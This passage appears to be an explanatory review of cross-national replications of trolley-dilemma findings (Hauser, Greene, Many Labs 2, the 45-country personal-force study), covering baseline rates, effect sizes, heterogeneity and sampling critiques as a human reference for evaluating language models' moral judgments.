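# Cross-national replications of moral dilemma effects and their use as a reference for language models

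## Moral dilemma effects and baseline rates

A sacrificial dilemma is a scenario in which someone can kill one or a few people to save a larger number. Philosophers invented the best-known ones, the trolley cases, to test moral principles. Psychologists turned them into experiments by asking a few hundred people whether the killing is acceptable, asking a few hundred others about a version with one detail changed, and comparing the answers. For a long time, most participants lived in WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) societies, so it was hard to tell whether the results applied to people in general or mainly to Western undergraduates.

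Between 2018 and 2022, several large projects presented sacrificial dilemmas to people in dozens of countries. Some differences between versions of a dilemma appeared in every group of countries tested. For example, people were less accepting of killing when it required the killer's own muscular force. But the share of people who accepted a given sacrifice varied considerably from country to country. This matters in practice now that researchers give the same dilemmas to language models and compare the answers with people's.

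### The switch, loop and footbridge cases

The philosopher Philippa Foot started the discussion with a trolley driver whose brakes fail. *The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985) replaced the driver with a bystander and added the variants that experimenters still use. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and the bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the loop case, the side track curves back towards the five, so the trolley would still kill them if the one person's body did not stop it. In the footbridge case, the bystander stands above the track beside a very large man and can push him off the bridge, killing him, so that his body stops the trolley before it reaches the five.

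*A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007) reports that 89% of its web volunteers thought it permissible to divert a trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, while 11% thought it permissible to shove a man into its path to save five.

Researchers usually explain the gap by two factors. One is intention, which in these experiments refers to the structure of the story and not to anyone's state of mind. The victim's death counts as intended if it is the means of saving the others, and as unintended if it is a side effect. Thomson's test is to imagine that the one person vanishes just before the bystander acts. In the switch case the five still survive, since the trolley runs down an empty side track. In the loop and footbridge cases the five die, because nothing stops the trolley.

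The other factor is personal force. In *Pushing Moral Buttons*, Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009) say that an agent applies it when the force that hits the victim comes from the agent's muscles. Pushing someone with bare hands or a pole counts. Shooting someone or pulling a lever that drops a weight on him does not, because the force comes from an explosion or gravity. Of the switch, loop and footbridge cases, only the footbridge case involves personal force.

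Moving from switch to footbridge changes both factors at once, along with a few others, such as whether the bystander touches the victim. The gap between 89% and 11% therefore cannot show how much either factor contributes. Experimenters address this by comparing more similar cases. Greene and colleagues compared pushing the man off the bridge with a pole to dropping him through a trapdoor by flipping a switch right next to him. In both cases he is killed as a means of saving the others, and the bystander stands in the same place, so a difference in judgment points to personal force.

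The idea that intention matters long predates trolley problems. Philosophers call it the principle (or doctrine) of double effect and trace it to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, the principle sometimes permits causing a harm as a foreseen side effect of a good end even where it would forbid causing the same harm as a means to that end. A traditional formulation sets four conditions. The act must be good in itself, or at least indifferent. The agent must intend the good effect and not the bad one. The bad effect must not produce the good one. The good effect must be weighty enough to justify allowing the bad one.

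On the usual reading, throwing the switch meets all four conditions, while pushing the man breaks the third. By Thomson's test, the victim in the loop case is as necessary to the rescue as the man on the bridge, so the principle ought to treat the two cases alike. But Thomson could not believe that an extra stretch of track made a major moral difference. She concluded that the bystander may turn the trolley in the loop case too, and that "using a person" therefore cannot be what separates permissible cases from impermissible ones. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) found that on average 81% of a country's participants accepted the sacrifice in the switch case, 72% in the loop case and 51% in the footbridge case.

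According to the encyclopedia's entry, people are readier to call a result intended when they disapprove of it, so whether they describe a death as a mere side effect may partly depend on the moral verdict that the description is supposed to explain. Philosophers still dispute whether double effect accounts for the trolley intuitions at all. The experiments can proceed without settling that dispute, because they only require one version of a story to have a feature that another lacks.

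### Baseline rate and effect

Take two versions of a dilemma and code them 0 and 1, say a lever version and a pushing version. For country c, write

judgment = a(c) + b(c) × version

Here a(c) is the baseline rate, which is the share of people in country c who accept the sacrifice in version 0, or their mean rating of it if the study uses a scale. The effect, b(c), is the change in that share or rating from version 0 to version 1. The two can vary separately, as these invented figures for two countries show.

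| Dilemma | Country | Accept version 0, a(c) | Accept version 1 | Effect, b(c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | P | 90% | 60% | −30 points |
| X | Q | 60% | 30% | −30 points |
| Y | P | 70% | 50% | −20 points |
| Y | Q | 70% | 20% | −50 points |

On dilemma X, the effect is the same size in countries P and Q, but their baseline rates are 30 points apart. An experimenter who looked only at b would call the two countries the same, even though a majority in P approves of version 1 and a majority in Q rejects it. On dilemma Y, the baseline rates are the same, but the effect is more than twice as large in Q.

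"The two countries agree" can therefore mean at least three things. They may put the cases in the same order, which requires only that b has the same sign in both, as it does for P and Q on both dilemmas. They may show the same size of effect, as they do on X. Or they may have the same baseline rate, as they do for version 0 of Y. An equal, nonzero effect implies the same order, but countries with the same order can differ in effect size. An equal baseline rate in one version doesn't imply an equal rate in the other. Matching baseline rates in every version is the most demanding claim, because it implies both the same order and the same effect size.

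Hauser and colleagues and Awad and colleagues both found the switch case more acceptable than the footbridge case. Their acceptance rates for the switch case were similar, at 89% and 81%, but their rates for the footbridge case were 11% and 51%. Several differences between the studies could explain this gap. Hauser and colleagues asked in 2003 and 2004 whether the act was morally permissible, while Awad and colleagues asked, from 2017 on, what the man in the story should do, and their participants were mostly young men. Whichever difference is responsible, both studies support the claim that people find the footbridge case worse than the switch case, but only the Hauser data support the claim that nearly everyone rejects the footbridge sacrifice.

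### Putting a number on an effect

Percentage points are only one way to express b. Many studies ask for a rating instead, and a one-point difference doesn't mean the same thing on a seven-point scale as on a nine-point scale. Cohen's d addresses this by dividing the difference between two group means by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. If ratings of the two versions differ by 1 point and the standard deviation is 2, d is 0.5. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, though Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, warns that these benchmarks are arbitrary and recommends comparing an effect with related ones in the literature. The same raw difference gives a smaller d in countries where people's answers vary more.

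For yes-or-no answers, many papers report an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. *What are the odds you will read this article?* uses the example of a die, where the odds of throwing a six are 1/6 divided by 5/6, or 0.2. The odds ratio is the odds of acceptance in one version of a dilemma divided by the odds in the other. On dilemma X, the odds of acceptance go from 9 to 1.5 in country P, an odds ratio of about 0.17, and from 1.5 to about 0.43 in country Q, an odds ratio of about 0.29. Acceptance falls by 30 percentage points in both countries, but the odds ratios differ, so a claim that the effect is the same size everywhere needs to specify the scale.

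An interaction occurs when the effect of one factor depends on another. Suppose people rate four stories from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable). When the death is a side effect, they give 6 whether or not the agent uses personal force. When the death is the means, they give 5.5 without personal force and 4 with it. Personal force doesn't change the rating in the first pair but lowers it by 1.5 points in the second, so the interaction is 1.5 points. Greene and colleagues reported a pattern of this kind, and later teams set out to check whether it holds outside the West.

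### Replications, Bayes factors and heterogeneity

Researchers have mostly checked moral dilemma effects through multi-site replication, in which many laboratories run the same protocol at once and pool their data. Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, did this with 140 laboratories in 45 countries. Their study was also a Registered Report, meaning that peer reviewers approved the methods and analysis plan before anyone collected the data. This prevents researchers from quietly picking whichever analysis came out best, and lets readers see where they departed from the plan.

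Bago and colleagues based their conclusions on Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is how much more probable the data are under one hypothesis, here that there is an effect, than under another, here that there is none. A value of 20 means the data are 20 times as probable if the effect exists, and a value of 1/20 is equally strong evidence that it does not. They committed in advance to treating anything above 10 as a successful replication, anything below 1/10 as a null result, and everything in between as inconclusive. Unlike a null result, an inconclusive result means the data did not clearly favor either hypothesis, often because the sample was too small. The Bayes factor also depends on how large an effect the first hypothesis predicts. Bago and colleagues based that prediction on the effect sizes they expected to find, and reported how far they could have changed it without altering their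 conclusion.

With many sites, we can ask whether b is the same at all of them. Even if it is, the estimates will differ a little because each site tests a limited number of people. Heterogeneity is variation beyond what chance would produce, and three statistics describe it. Q is the sum of the squared distances of the sites' estimates from their average, with more weight given to the more precise estimates. If only chance caused the differences, Q would be around the number of sites minus one. I-squared is the percentage of Q above that value. With 20 sites and a Q of 38, it is (38 − 19)/38, or 50%, which means half of the observed variation reflects real differences. Tau is the standard deviation of the true effects across sites, in the same units as the effect.

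I-squared compares real variation with sampling error, so it rises as studies get larger even if the true effects stay the same. Higgins and López-López (2025), in *Reflections on the I-squared index for measuring inconsistency in meta-analysis*, explain why it is a mistake to read it as the amount of heterogeneity, as many readers do. Suppose the average d across sites is 0.4 and tau, the standard deviation of the true effects, is 0.1. I-squared is roughly 25% with about 67 people per version at each site, and roughly 80% with 800. In both cases the true effect at most sites lies between 0.2 and 0.6, so the two versions come out in the same order at practically every site. A high I-squared is therefore no argument against a universal order, and a low one from small samples is weak evidence that the effects are equal in size. Tau is a better guide to how much the effects differ.

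### Who is in the sample

Most of the data on moral dilemmas come from convenience samples, which are made up of people who were easy to reach, such as students, crowdworkers and website visitors. The laboratories that worked with Bago and colleagues recruited from their own participant pools and online platforms. The people who finished the survey had a mean age of 26, and about 65% were women. Of the visitors to Awad and colleagues' website who filled in an optional survey, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had been to college. Researchers can build a representative sample by selecting or weighting people to mirror a defined population, such as the adults of one country, but this is expensive. Awad and colleagues wrote in 2020 that, as far as they knew, nobody had ever tried to collect moral preferences from nationally representative samples in 42 countries.

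How much this hurts depends on whether the researcher wants a or b. Suppose students are 10 points more willing than their compatriots to accept any sacrifice. If the experimenter assigns each student at random to one version, the extra 10 points turn up in both groups and cancel when the experimenter subtracts one group from the other. The estimate of b is fine. The estimate of a is 10 points too high, and recruiting ten thousand more students will only make the wrong number more precise. (In Awad and colleagues' survey each visitor answered all three cases in random order. Comparing people with themselves gives much the same protection.)

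An effect measured in a sample carries over to the rest of the country only if other people react to the change of version in the same way, and they may not. In one of Greene and colleagues' experiments, men gave higher ratings than women, and the difference was larger when the story involved no personal force. The measured effect of personal force would then depend on the mix of men and women. An unrepresentative sample can get the order of two cases right and the size of the gap between them somewhat wrong. The baseline rate is more sensitive to who is in the sample than either the order or the gap.

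Suppose a researcher gives a language model the three trolley cases many times, finds that it accepts the sacrifice in 85% of runs for the switch case, 75% for the loop case and 40% for the footbridge case, and calls this human-like. The claim might be that the model ranks the cases as people do, that it reacts to personal force or intention about as strongly as people do, or that it accepts each sacrifice about as often as people do. The last claim is only clear if the researcher also says which people, since acceptance rates differ between countries and few of the samples are nationally representative. Which of these kinds of agreement, in case order, effect size or baseline rate, do the human data support as a standard?

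## The Many Labs projects and their trolley dilemmas

Many Labs is a series of multi-site replications of published psychology experiments. The first project tested 13 effects in 36 samples totaling 6,344 people. Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) report in *Many Labs 2* that the size of an effect in that project depended mostly on which effect was tested and hardly on who took part or where, and that the effects that did vary between samples were large. None of the 13 effects involved a sacrificial dilemma. The closest was a well-known problem about two programs for fighting a disease outbreak, where lives are at stake but nobody has to kill anyone.

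The rounds after Many Labs 2 contain no sacrificial dilemma either. Many Labs 3 repeated ten effects in student samples, Many Labs 4 tested a single effect about reminders of death, and Many Labs 5 revisited ten earlier replications whose methods the original researchers had disputed. Only Many Labs 2 has trolley comparisons, and it has two.

### 28 experiments in 125 samples

Many Labs 2 tested 28 effects in 125 samples, with 15,305 people in 36 countries and territories. Because 28 experiments were too many for one session, Klein and colleagues split them into slates of 13 and 15, each about 30 minutes long, and gave each sample one slate. Participants did the tasks in random order. Each slate included one trolley comparison, so different groups of people answered the two comparisons.

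Reviewers approved the protocols before data collection, and the team asked the original researchers for their materials and for any conditions they thought were necessary for an effect. Laboratories that worked in another language translated the materials, then translated them back into English to check for changes in meaning. Each laboratory agreed to test at least 80 people, and none could see any results before it stopped collecting data. The materials are public, and researchers have since given many of the items to language models.

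The median sample had 99 people. The mean age was 22 in one slate and 23 in the other, and just under two thirds of the participants were women. Most participants were probably students. Klein and colleagues analyzed undergraduates separately for one task in the second slate, and 4,599 of the 8,000 people who answered it were undergraduates. Of the 125 samples, 39 came from the United States, nine from the Netherlands, six from Poland and six from Africa (Nigeria, South Africa and Tanzania).

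### The two trolley comparisons

Both comparisons come from a web study in which Hauser and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether people judge by principles they can state. Most participants could not give a justification that explained the pattern of their answers.

Klein and colleagues' Trolley Dilemma 1 compares the switch case with the footbridge case. In this version of the switch case, someone on board the runaway train turns it so that it kills one person instead of five. Half of the participants judged that act, and the other half judged pushing a man off the bridge.

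Trolley Dilemma 2 compares two cases in which a man can throw a switch to send a train onto a looping side track, where it will kill one person instead of five. In Ned's case, the loop case, a man on the side track is the only thing heavy enough to stop the train. In Oscar's case, a heavy object stops the train, and a man happens to be standing in front of it. By Thomson's test, if the man on the side track vanished, Ned's five would die and Oscar's five would survive.

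| Case | Comparison | How the one person dies | Hauser and colleagues | Many Labs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Trolley Dilemma 1 | Side effect, no personal force | 89% | 71% |
| Oscar (heavy object) | Trolley Dilemma 2 | Side effect, no personal force | 72% | 64% |
| Ned (loop) | Trolley Dilemma 2 | Means, no personal force | 56% | 53% |
| Footbridge | Trolley Dilemma 1 | Means, personal force | 11% | 17% |

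The percentages are the shares who called the act permissible. In Many Labs 2, the switch and footbridge answers come from 6,842 people and the Ned and Oscar answers from 7,923. The team excluded anyone who answered in under four seconds. For Trolley Dilemma 1, the odds ratio was 11.54 and d was 1.35 (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 1.41). For Trolley Dilemma 2, the odds ratio was 1.58 and d was 0.25 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.30).

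Klein and colleagues classify both comparisons under the principle of double effect, but only Trolley Dilemma 2 isolates it, because the switch and footbridge cases in Trolley Dilemma 1 also differ in personal force.

Acceptance falls by 7 points from the switch case to Oscar's, by 11 from Oscar's to Ned's, and by 36 from Ned's to the footbridge. The last step accounts for two thirds of the 54-point gap between the switch and the footbridge, although the victim is a means in both Ned's case and the footbridge. The footbridge differs from Ned's case in that the agent pushes someone by hand, and in a few other ways, such as the agent standing next to the victim. This rough breakdown compares people from different slates, so it's less secure than the comparisons the experimenters randomized, but a 36-point difference is hard to attribute to which slate someone received.

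The replication reproduced the order of all four cases in Hauser and colleagues' study, but matched the baseline rates less closely. Acceptance in the switch case was 18 points lower in Many Labs 2, even though the story and the question about permissibility were the same. A change of question could explain the earlier gap between Hauser's footbridge figure and that of Awad and colleagues, but not this one. This gap could come from differences in samples or languages, the ten years between the studies, or the other tasks in the slate.

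### Significant in every sample, or in 18% of them

Trolley Dilemma 1 reached statistical significance in every sample, but Trolley Dilemma 2 did so in only 11 of 60 (18%). This low rate does not mean that the Trolley Dilemma 2 effect exists in only a few places.

Suppose the true difference between Oscar's case and Ned's were exactly 11 points at every site. An average site had about 132 people, 66 for each version. With groups that small, chance alone typically moves the observed difference by 8 or 9 points in either direction, and the test that Klein and colleagues used would be significant only about 20% of the time. One would therefore expect around 12 significant results in 60 samples, and there were 11. If there were no effect anywhere, one would expect one or two significant results in each direction, but all 11 were in the same direction.

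Klein and colleagues calculate that a study needs 506 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size, compared with 20 for Trolley Dilemma 1. Few of their samples were close to that large, so they pooled the data and found a highly statistically significant effect (p ≈ 10⁻²³).

Heterogeneity gives a more direct check. If the effect existed at some sites and not at others, the estimates would vary more than sampling error predicts. For Trolley Dilemma 2, Q was 60.4 with 59 degrees of freedom, almost exactly what chance predicts. The published I-squared is 12%, with a confidence interval from 0% to 33%. The simple formula from Q would give 2%, but Klein and colleagues used a different estimator. These results are consistent with one modest effect nearly everywhere, but also with some real variation that samples of this size could not detect.

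### Two ways of getting d from percentages

The replication team describes the Trolley Dilemma 1 effect as about half its original size, since d fell from 2.50 to 1.35. This overstates the drop somewhat, because the two values match different formulas for d.

The replication's figure fits a conversion from the odds ratio:

d = ln(odds ratio) × √3/π

Converting the odds ratio to d assumes that each person has a continuous degree of approval and says yes if it is above some threshold. If approval follows a logistic distribution, which is a bell curve with slightly fat tails, the natural logarithm of the odds ratio is the distance between the two group means. Dividing that distance by the distribution's standard deviation, π/√3, gives d. Here ln(11.54) is 2.446, and multiplying by √3/π, or 0.551, gives 1.35.

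The original study's d of 2.50 is consistent with a conversion from w, an effect size for tables of counts. Here w is the square root of the chi-square statistic divided by the number of people, √(1615.96/2646), or 0.78. For a two-by-two table, w is the correlation r between the version people read and the answer they gave, and r converts to d as 2r/√(1 − r²), which gives 2.50.

With the odds-ratio formula the original would be about 2.3. With the formula for w, the replication would be about 1.3.

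| | Original | Replication | Replication as share of original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley Dilemma 1, percentage points | 78 | 54 | 69% |
| Trolley Dilemma 1, d from odds ratio | 2.31 | 1.35 | 58% |
| Trolley Dilemma 1, d from w | 2.50 | 1.30 | 52% |
| Trolley Dilemma 2, percentage points | 16 | 11 | 69% |
| Trolley Dilemma 2, d from odds ratio | 0.39 | 0.25 | 65% |

The mismatch has the opposite effect for Trolley Dilemma 2, which shrank slightly more than the published figures suggest. Its published original d of 0.34 also fits the formula for w, while the odds ratio would give 0.39. Both effects still replicated, and both were smaller than in the original studies. But the size of a new result, from people or a language model, can be compared with the human effect only if both are calculated with the same formula, because the choice of formula moves d by up to 0.2 for an effect as large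 as Trolley Dilemma 1.

### How much the effects varied between samples

The effect in Trolley Dilemma 1 varied between samples, with an I-squared of 54% (interval 32% to 66%) and a tau of .10. If that tau were in units of d, the true effect would lie between about 1.15 and 1.55 at most sites, which is almost certainly too narrow a range.

Klein and colleagues don't give a unit for tau, but their other numbers fit the correlation scale, on which they plot their results, better than units of d. An average site for this comparison had 116 people, which makes the sampling error of d about 0.25. For real differences to account for 54% of the observed variance, tau would have to be about 0.27 in units of d. The same calculation on the correlation scale gives about .07, much closer to the published .10. The mismatch with units of d is larger for Knobe's side-effect finding, described below, where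 the published tau is .14 and would have to be around 0.7 in units of d.

The published tau values also look rounded. Nearly all of them are .00, .10, .14, .22 or .24, which are the square roots of 0, .01, .02, .05 and .06, as if someone had rounded the variance to two decimals before taking the root. Another effect in the project has an I-squared of 65% and a tau of .00, which is possible only if the tau was rounded to zero. The .00 for Trolley Dilemma 2 therefore means a small tau rather than exactly zero.

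| Effect | Pooled d | I-squared | Published tau | Rough tau in units of d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley Dilemma 1 | 1.35 | 54% | .10 | 0.27 |
| Trolley Dilemma 2 | 0.25 | 12% | .00 | 0.07 |
| Knobe's side-effect finding | 1.75 | 93% | .14 | 0.7 |

Based on these figures, the true effect for Trolley Dilemma 1 is between roughly 0.8 and 1.9 at most sites. This range is wide, but even its low end is a large effect by the usual benchmarks. For Trolley Dilemma 2, the range is about 0.1 to 0.4.

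Knobe's finding is useful here because it is also about morality and intention, and it varied far more. In the original experiment, the philosopher Joshua Knobe described someone who goes ahead with a plan knowing, but not caring, that it will have a side effect. When the side effect was harmful, 82% of participants said the person brought it about intentionally, compared with 23% when it was helpful. (This is the tendency, mentioned earlier with double effect, to call a result intended when one disapproves of it.) Klein and colleagues asked for ratings on a seven-point scale, which averaged 5.34 for harm and 2.17 for help. The resulting d of 1.75 was larger than the original 1.45.

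About 95% of the samples showed a significant Knobe effect and none showed the reverse, but the size of the effect varied a great deal, with a plausible range from about 0.3 to above 3. Many Labs 2 could therefore detect large variation between places, and the trolley effects varied much less.

Klein and colleagues also fitted one model to all 28 effects together. They report intraclass correlations, which measure the share of the variation that a grouping accounts for, of .782 when they group by effect and .004 when they group by sample. Knowing which experiment was run therefore predicts the size of the difference far better than knowing which sample took part, which hardly helps at all.

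The .004 rules out only samples that show larger effects across the board. A country with an unusually large trolley effect and ordinary effects in the other studies would add almost nothing to it, because that difference would fall in the remaining fifth of the variation, along with sampling error. The .004 also does not apply to baseline rates, since the model includes only effects.

### People who already knew the problem

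Hauser and colleagues warned in advance that the effect might be weaker among people who had seen trolley problems before, so the replication team asked participants whether they had, and more than half said yes. For Trolley Dilemma 1, d was 1.47 among the 3,069 people who didn't know the task and 1.20 among the 4,107 who did. For Trolley Dilemma 2, it was 0.27 and 0.24, which is no real difference.

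For 12 of the 28 effects, the original researchers or reviewers had named a condition that might matter. The data clearly supported the prediction only for Trolley Dilemma 1, where the condition was familiarity with trolley problems. Participants weren't randomly assigned to be familiar with them, though, so another difference, such as more education or a philosophy course, could be responsible. Familiarity also complicated the later 45-country study by Bago and colleagues.

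The position of the task in the session made little difference. For Trolley Dilemma 1, d was 1.57 when the task came first and 1.21 when it came last, but the subgroups were small and their confidence intervals overlap. For Trolley Dilemma 2, d was 0.20 when it came first and 0.24 when it came last. Neither effect differed detectably between people tested in a laboratory and people tested online.

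### The WEIRDness score and its critics

To look for cultural differences, Klein and colleagues gave each sample a WEIRDness score based on its country. Western countries got 1 and Eastern countries 0, and for wealth, developed countries got 1 and emerging ones 0. Scores for education, industrialization and democracy came from international indices, and the country's score was the average of all five. Samples above the overall mean, about 0.70, counted as WEIRD and the rest as less WEIRD. The slate with Trolley Dilemma 1 had 42 WEIRD samples and 22 less WEIRD ones, and the slate with Trolley Dilemma 2 had 44 and 17.

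The two groups did not differ significantly on Trolley Dilemma 2 (p = .34). The difference on Trolley Dilemma 1 was significant at the usual threshold (p = .03), but not at the threshold of .004 that the team set because it was running 13 such tests in that slate. Knobe's finding was one of only three effects out of 28 that passed the stricter threshold. Even there, the split explained little, since adding it to the model only lowered I-squared from 93% to 91%.

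The sharpest criticism comes from *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* (Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues, 2024). Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan, who coined the acronym WEIRD, are co-authors. They object that it was a rhetorical device to make psychologists notice their samples, not a measuring instrument. Splitting the WEIRD score into two groups makes the problem worse, because Chile ends up with Germany and Sweden, while Uruguay and Costa Rica, also in Latin America, fall in the other group.

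They also doubt that the participants were culturally different enough. The sites were universities and Amazon's crowdworking platform, and students everywhere tend to be richer, better educated and more like Americans than their compatriots. The score described the site's country, not the individual participant, although about 16% of participants were migrants. At the site in the United Arab Emirates, 61% were.

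Schimmelpfennig and colleagues measured the lack of cultural variety in Many Labs 2 with an index of cultural distance computed from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of beliefs and values. The average site was 0.055 from the United States, closer than Germany, at 0.069, though the American sites, at zero, pull that average down. Even so, 91% of the samples were within 0.15 of the United States, while distances worldwide go up to about 0.3.

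They used a simulation to estimate how often the WEIRD comparison would detect a real cultural difference. They started with an effect that had a d of 0.35 in the United States, made it shrink with cultural distance, and tested it across 60 sites drawn like those in Many Labs 2. The comparison detected the difference in 28% of runs when the effect vanished in the most distant countries, and in 4% when it fell by half there.

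This matters less for larger effects, because power rises with effect size. The simulations stop at a d of 0.7, half that of Trolley Dilemma 1, which contrasts the switch and footbridge cases. For that dilemma, the comparison was probably a fair test of big differences between the countries sampled. For Trolley Dilemma 2, with a d of 0.25, it was a very weak test, so finding no difference between WEIRD and less WEIRD samples is little evidence about whether the distinction between means and side effects matters equally across cultures.

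Schimmelpfennig and colleagues reanalyzed the data using cultural distance in place of the WEIRD split. They report that this didn't substantially change the conclusions of Many Labs 2, but it did change the results for the trolley cases. For Trolley Dilemma 1, the original split shows a larger effect in WEIRD samples, by about .07 as a correlation or roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, and cultural distance adds nothing significant. For Trolley Dilemma 2, cultural distance is significant, with a smaller effect in countries culturally further from the United States. If the slope is on the same correlation scale as the split, as the figures for other effects suggest, the difference between Ned's case and Oscar's would be less than half as large in a country at distance 0.15 as in the United States.

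That result would be important if it held up, but the same team found no significant slope for this comparison in its other models, which use individual answers and, in some versions, each person's country of birth. The result is best treated as a reason to test double effect in more distant cultures, not as evidence that it fades there.

This dispute is partly about what Many Labs 2 was for. Gervais (2021), who later joined the Schimmelpfennig team, argued in *Practical Methodological Reform Needs Good Theory* that it was a good test of whether results survive a move from one volunteer site to another, but he objected to the claims about WEIRDness. *Kinds of Replication* (2022) takes the same data as evidence against researchers who explain away failed replications by pointing to cultural context, since most effects either appeared or didn't, with little difference between samples. Both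 can be right, because sites can be varied enough to show that a result doesn't depend on one campus and still be too alike to show that it holds for most of humanity. Klein and colleagues concede much of this in the original article. They call the cultural analysis exploratory, say that the WEIRD split ignores the diversity within each group, and note that a real test would have to vary the sampling deliberately along each of the five WEIRD dimensions.

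### Baseline rates by country

Klein and colleagues report acceptance rates for the trolley cases only for all samples combined. About 39% of the project's participants were American, so the rates of 71% for the switch case and 17% for the footbridge case give American students more weight than an average across countries would.

The public data set records which site each answer came from, so anyone can compute the rates by country, but the estimates would be rough. Many countries contributed only one sample to the project, so they have data on one trolley comparison and none on the other. A typical sample of about 100 people leaves 50 for each version of the story, and a rate of 64% from 50 people has a margin of error of about plus or minus 13 points. Two countries could differ by 20 points by chance, and a real difference of 10 points would usually go undetected.

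## The 45-country replication of the personal force effect

Many Labs 2 did not show how much of the 36-point drop from the loop case to the footbridge case comes from the push itself, and how much from the agent standing next to the victim or touching him. Greene and colleagues had already written stories that separate these features. Starting in 2020, the Psychological Science Accelerator, a network of laboratories, presented most of these stories to people in 45 countries.

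### The original experiments

For the first experiment, Greene and colleagues approached people in public places in New York and Boston, paid them $3 and gave each of them one of four stories. In all four, a workman with a heavy backpack stands on a footbridge, and his body will stop the trolley if it lands on the track. A bystander called Joe pushes him off by hand, pushes him off with a pole, drops him through a trapdoor with a switch right beside him, or drops him through the trapdoor with a distant switch. The four groups came to 468 people. (The published total, 620, is what one gets by adding the 152 people who read the loop case in a later experiment.)

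Using hands instead of a pole adds physical contact, which did not significantly change the ratings (p = .23). Moving the switch next to the victim adds proximity, which did not significantly change them either (p = .74). Replacing the nearby switch with the pole adds personal force, which lowered ratings by 0.40 standard deviations.

People might also object to the push because they doubt that one man could stop a trolley. The researchers therefore asked participants how likely the plan was to turn out as described, and adjusted the ratings for their answers. Participants who expected a worse outcome gave lower ratings, but the effect of personal force remained after the adjustment. The effect also appeared among 91 online volunteers who read about a speedboat whose driver can reach five drowning swimmers in time only by losing a passenger who can't swim. On a seven-point scale, they rated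 pushing the passenger out 2.28 by hand and 2.33 with an oar, and rated accelerating so that he fell off 3.3 (d = 0.69 for oar against accelerating).

In all of these stories the death is the means of saving the others. To vary intention too, Greene and colleagues gave 366 people one of four further stories. Two involve no personal force. One is the loop case, and the other is the same except that a heavy weight behind the man stops the trolley, so his death is a side effect. In the other two, a man on a narrow footbridge stands between Joe and the switch that would divert the trolley. Joe either pushes him out of the way, or runs for the switch and knocks him off in passing. The deliberate push got lower ratings than each of the other three, which did not differ significantly from one another. Greene and colleagues concluded that personal force matters only when the agent intends the harm,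 and that intention matters more when there is personal force.

The deliberate push is an awkward example of intention because Joe needs the man out of the way but doesn't need him to die. Thomson's test is to imagine that the man vanishes, and in that case the five would still survive. Greene and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that it may explain why ratings for this story were fairly high. They also reanalyzed 19 older stories, in which making the death a means lowered ratings by 0.67 points without personal force and by 1.61 points with it. Intention therefore had an effect on its own, but a smaller one than when combined with personal force.

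Greene and colleagues found no difference between the loop case and its copy with the weight, which conflicts with Many Labs 2. Hauser and colleagues had found a difference between two similar cases, Ned's and Oscar's. Greene and colleagues attributed that difference to wording, because Ned's story calls the victim a "heavy object" and Oscar's doesn't. If Many Labs 2 kept that wording, part of its d of 0.25 may be a reaction to the phrase. But the null result is weak evidence, because the standard formula gives about a 30% chance of detecting a d of 0.2 with groups of 152 and 74 people. Greene and colleagues put that chance at 97%.

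The finding is also a problem for philosophers who defend double effect on the grounds that it matches our intuitions. If those intuitions respond to intention mainly when the agent uses muscular force, the same argument would support treating muscular force as morally relevant, and few people think it matters in itself. Greene and colleagues treat "personal force" as a provisional label. They don't know whether throwing has the same effect as pushing, or whether pulling has the same effect as either, and the real factor might be that the agent and victim could struggle with each other.

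### Six trolley cases and their speedboat versions

Bago and colleagues had planned for 52 countries, but some laboratories dropped out. They translated the survey into 33 languages, and 27,502 people finished it. Each person read one of six trolley cases with a diagram, said whether the act was acceptable, and rated it from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable). Everyone then judged the speedboat version of the same case. Because they had just judged the trolley version, their speedboat answers are a check on the wording rather than an independent replication.

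| Case | What the bystander does | Victim's death | Personal force | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trapdoor | Hits a switch that drops the workman from the footbridge | Means | No | 1 |
| Pole | Pushes the workman off the footbridge with a pole | Means | Yes | 1 |
| Switch | Diverts the trolley onto a side track, where it hits the workman | Side effect | No | 2 |
| Loop | Diverts the trolley onto a looping track, where the workman's body stops it | Means | No | 2 |
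| Collision | Runs across a narrow footbridge to a switch and knocks the workman off | Side effect | Yes | 2 |
| Footbridge | Pushes the workman off the footbridge by hand | Means | Yes | 2 |

The trapdoor and pole cases (which the researchers call "footbridge switch" and "footbridge pole") differ in personal force, and Study 1 compares them. Study 2 tests the interaction with the other four:

interaction = (footbridge − loop) − (collision − switch)

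The first bracket is the effect of personal force when the death is a means, and the second is its effect when the death is a side effect. A negative result means force lowers ratings more when the death is a means. The switch and footbridge cases replace two of the 2009 stories, including the awkward story with the deliberate push. Bago and colleagues describe the replacements as structurally the same, though the footbridge case more clearly uses someone as a means.

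The replication compared the switch case with the trapdoor case to measure the effect of intention without personal force. The two cases belong to different studies, and Study 2 started in each group of countries only after Study 1 had produced a clear result there. Participants were therefore not randomly assigned to the two cases, so this comparison is less secure than the other two comparisons.

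The three groups of countries are the Eastern, Southern and Western clusters from the Moral Machine experiment. The labels match geography only loosely. For example, Brazil, Russia, Singapore and Kazakhstan count as Western, while France, Czechia and Turkey count as Southern. Two thirds of the participants were in the Western cluster, and 43% of those in the Eastern cluster were from China.

### Four in five participants dropped

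The registered analysis excluded anyone who already knew this kind of dilemma, found the material confusing, had technical problems, was not a native speaker of the survey's language, gave absurd answers to simple questions or failed an attention check. Together these criteria removed 80.6% of the participants. The shares in the table overlap because many people met more than one criterion.

| Reason | Eastern | Southern | Western | All |
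|---|---|---|---|---|
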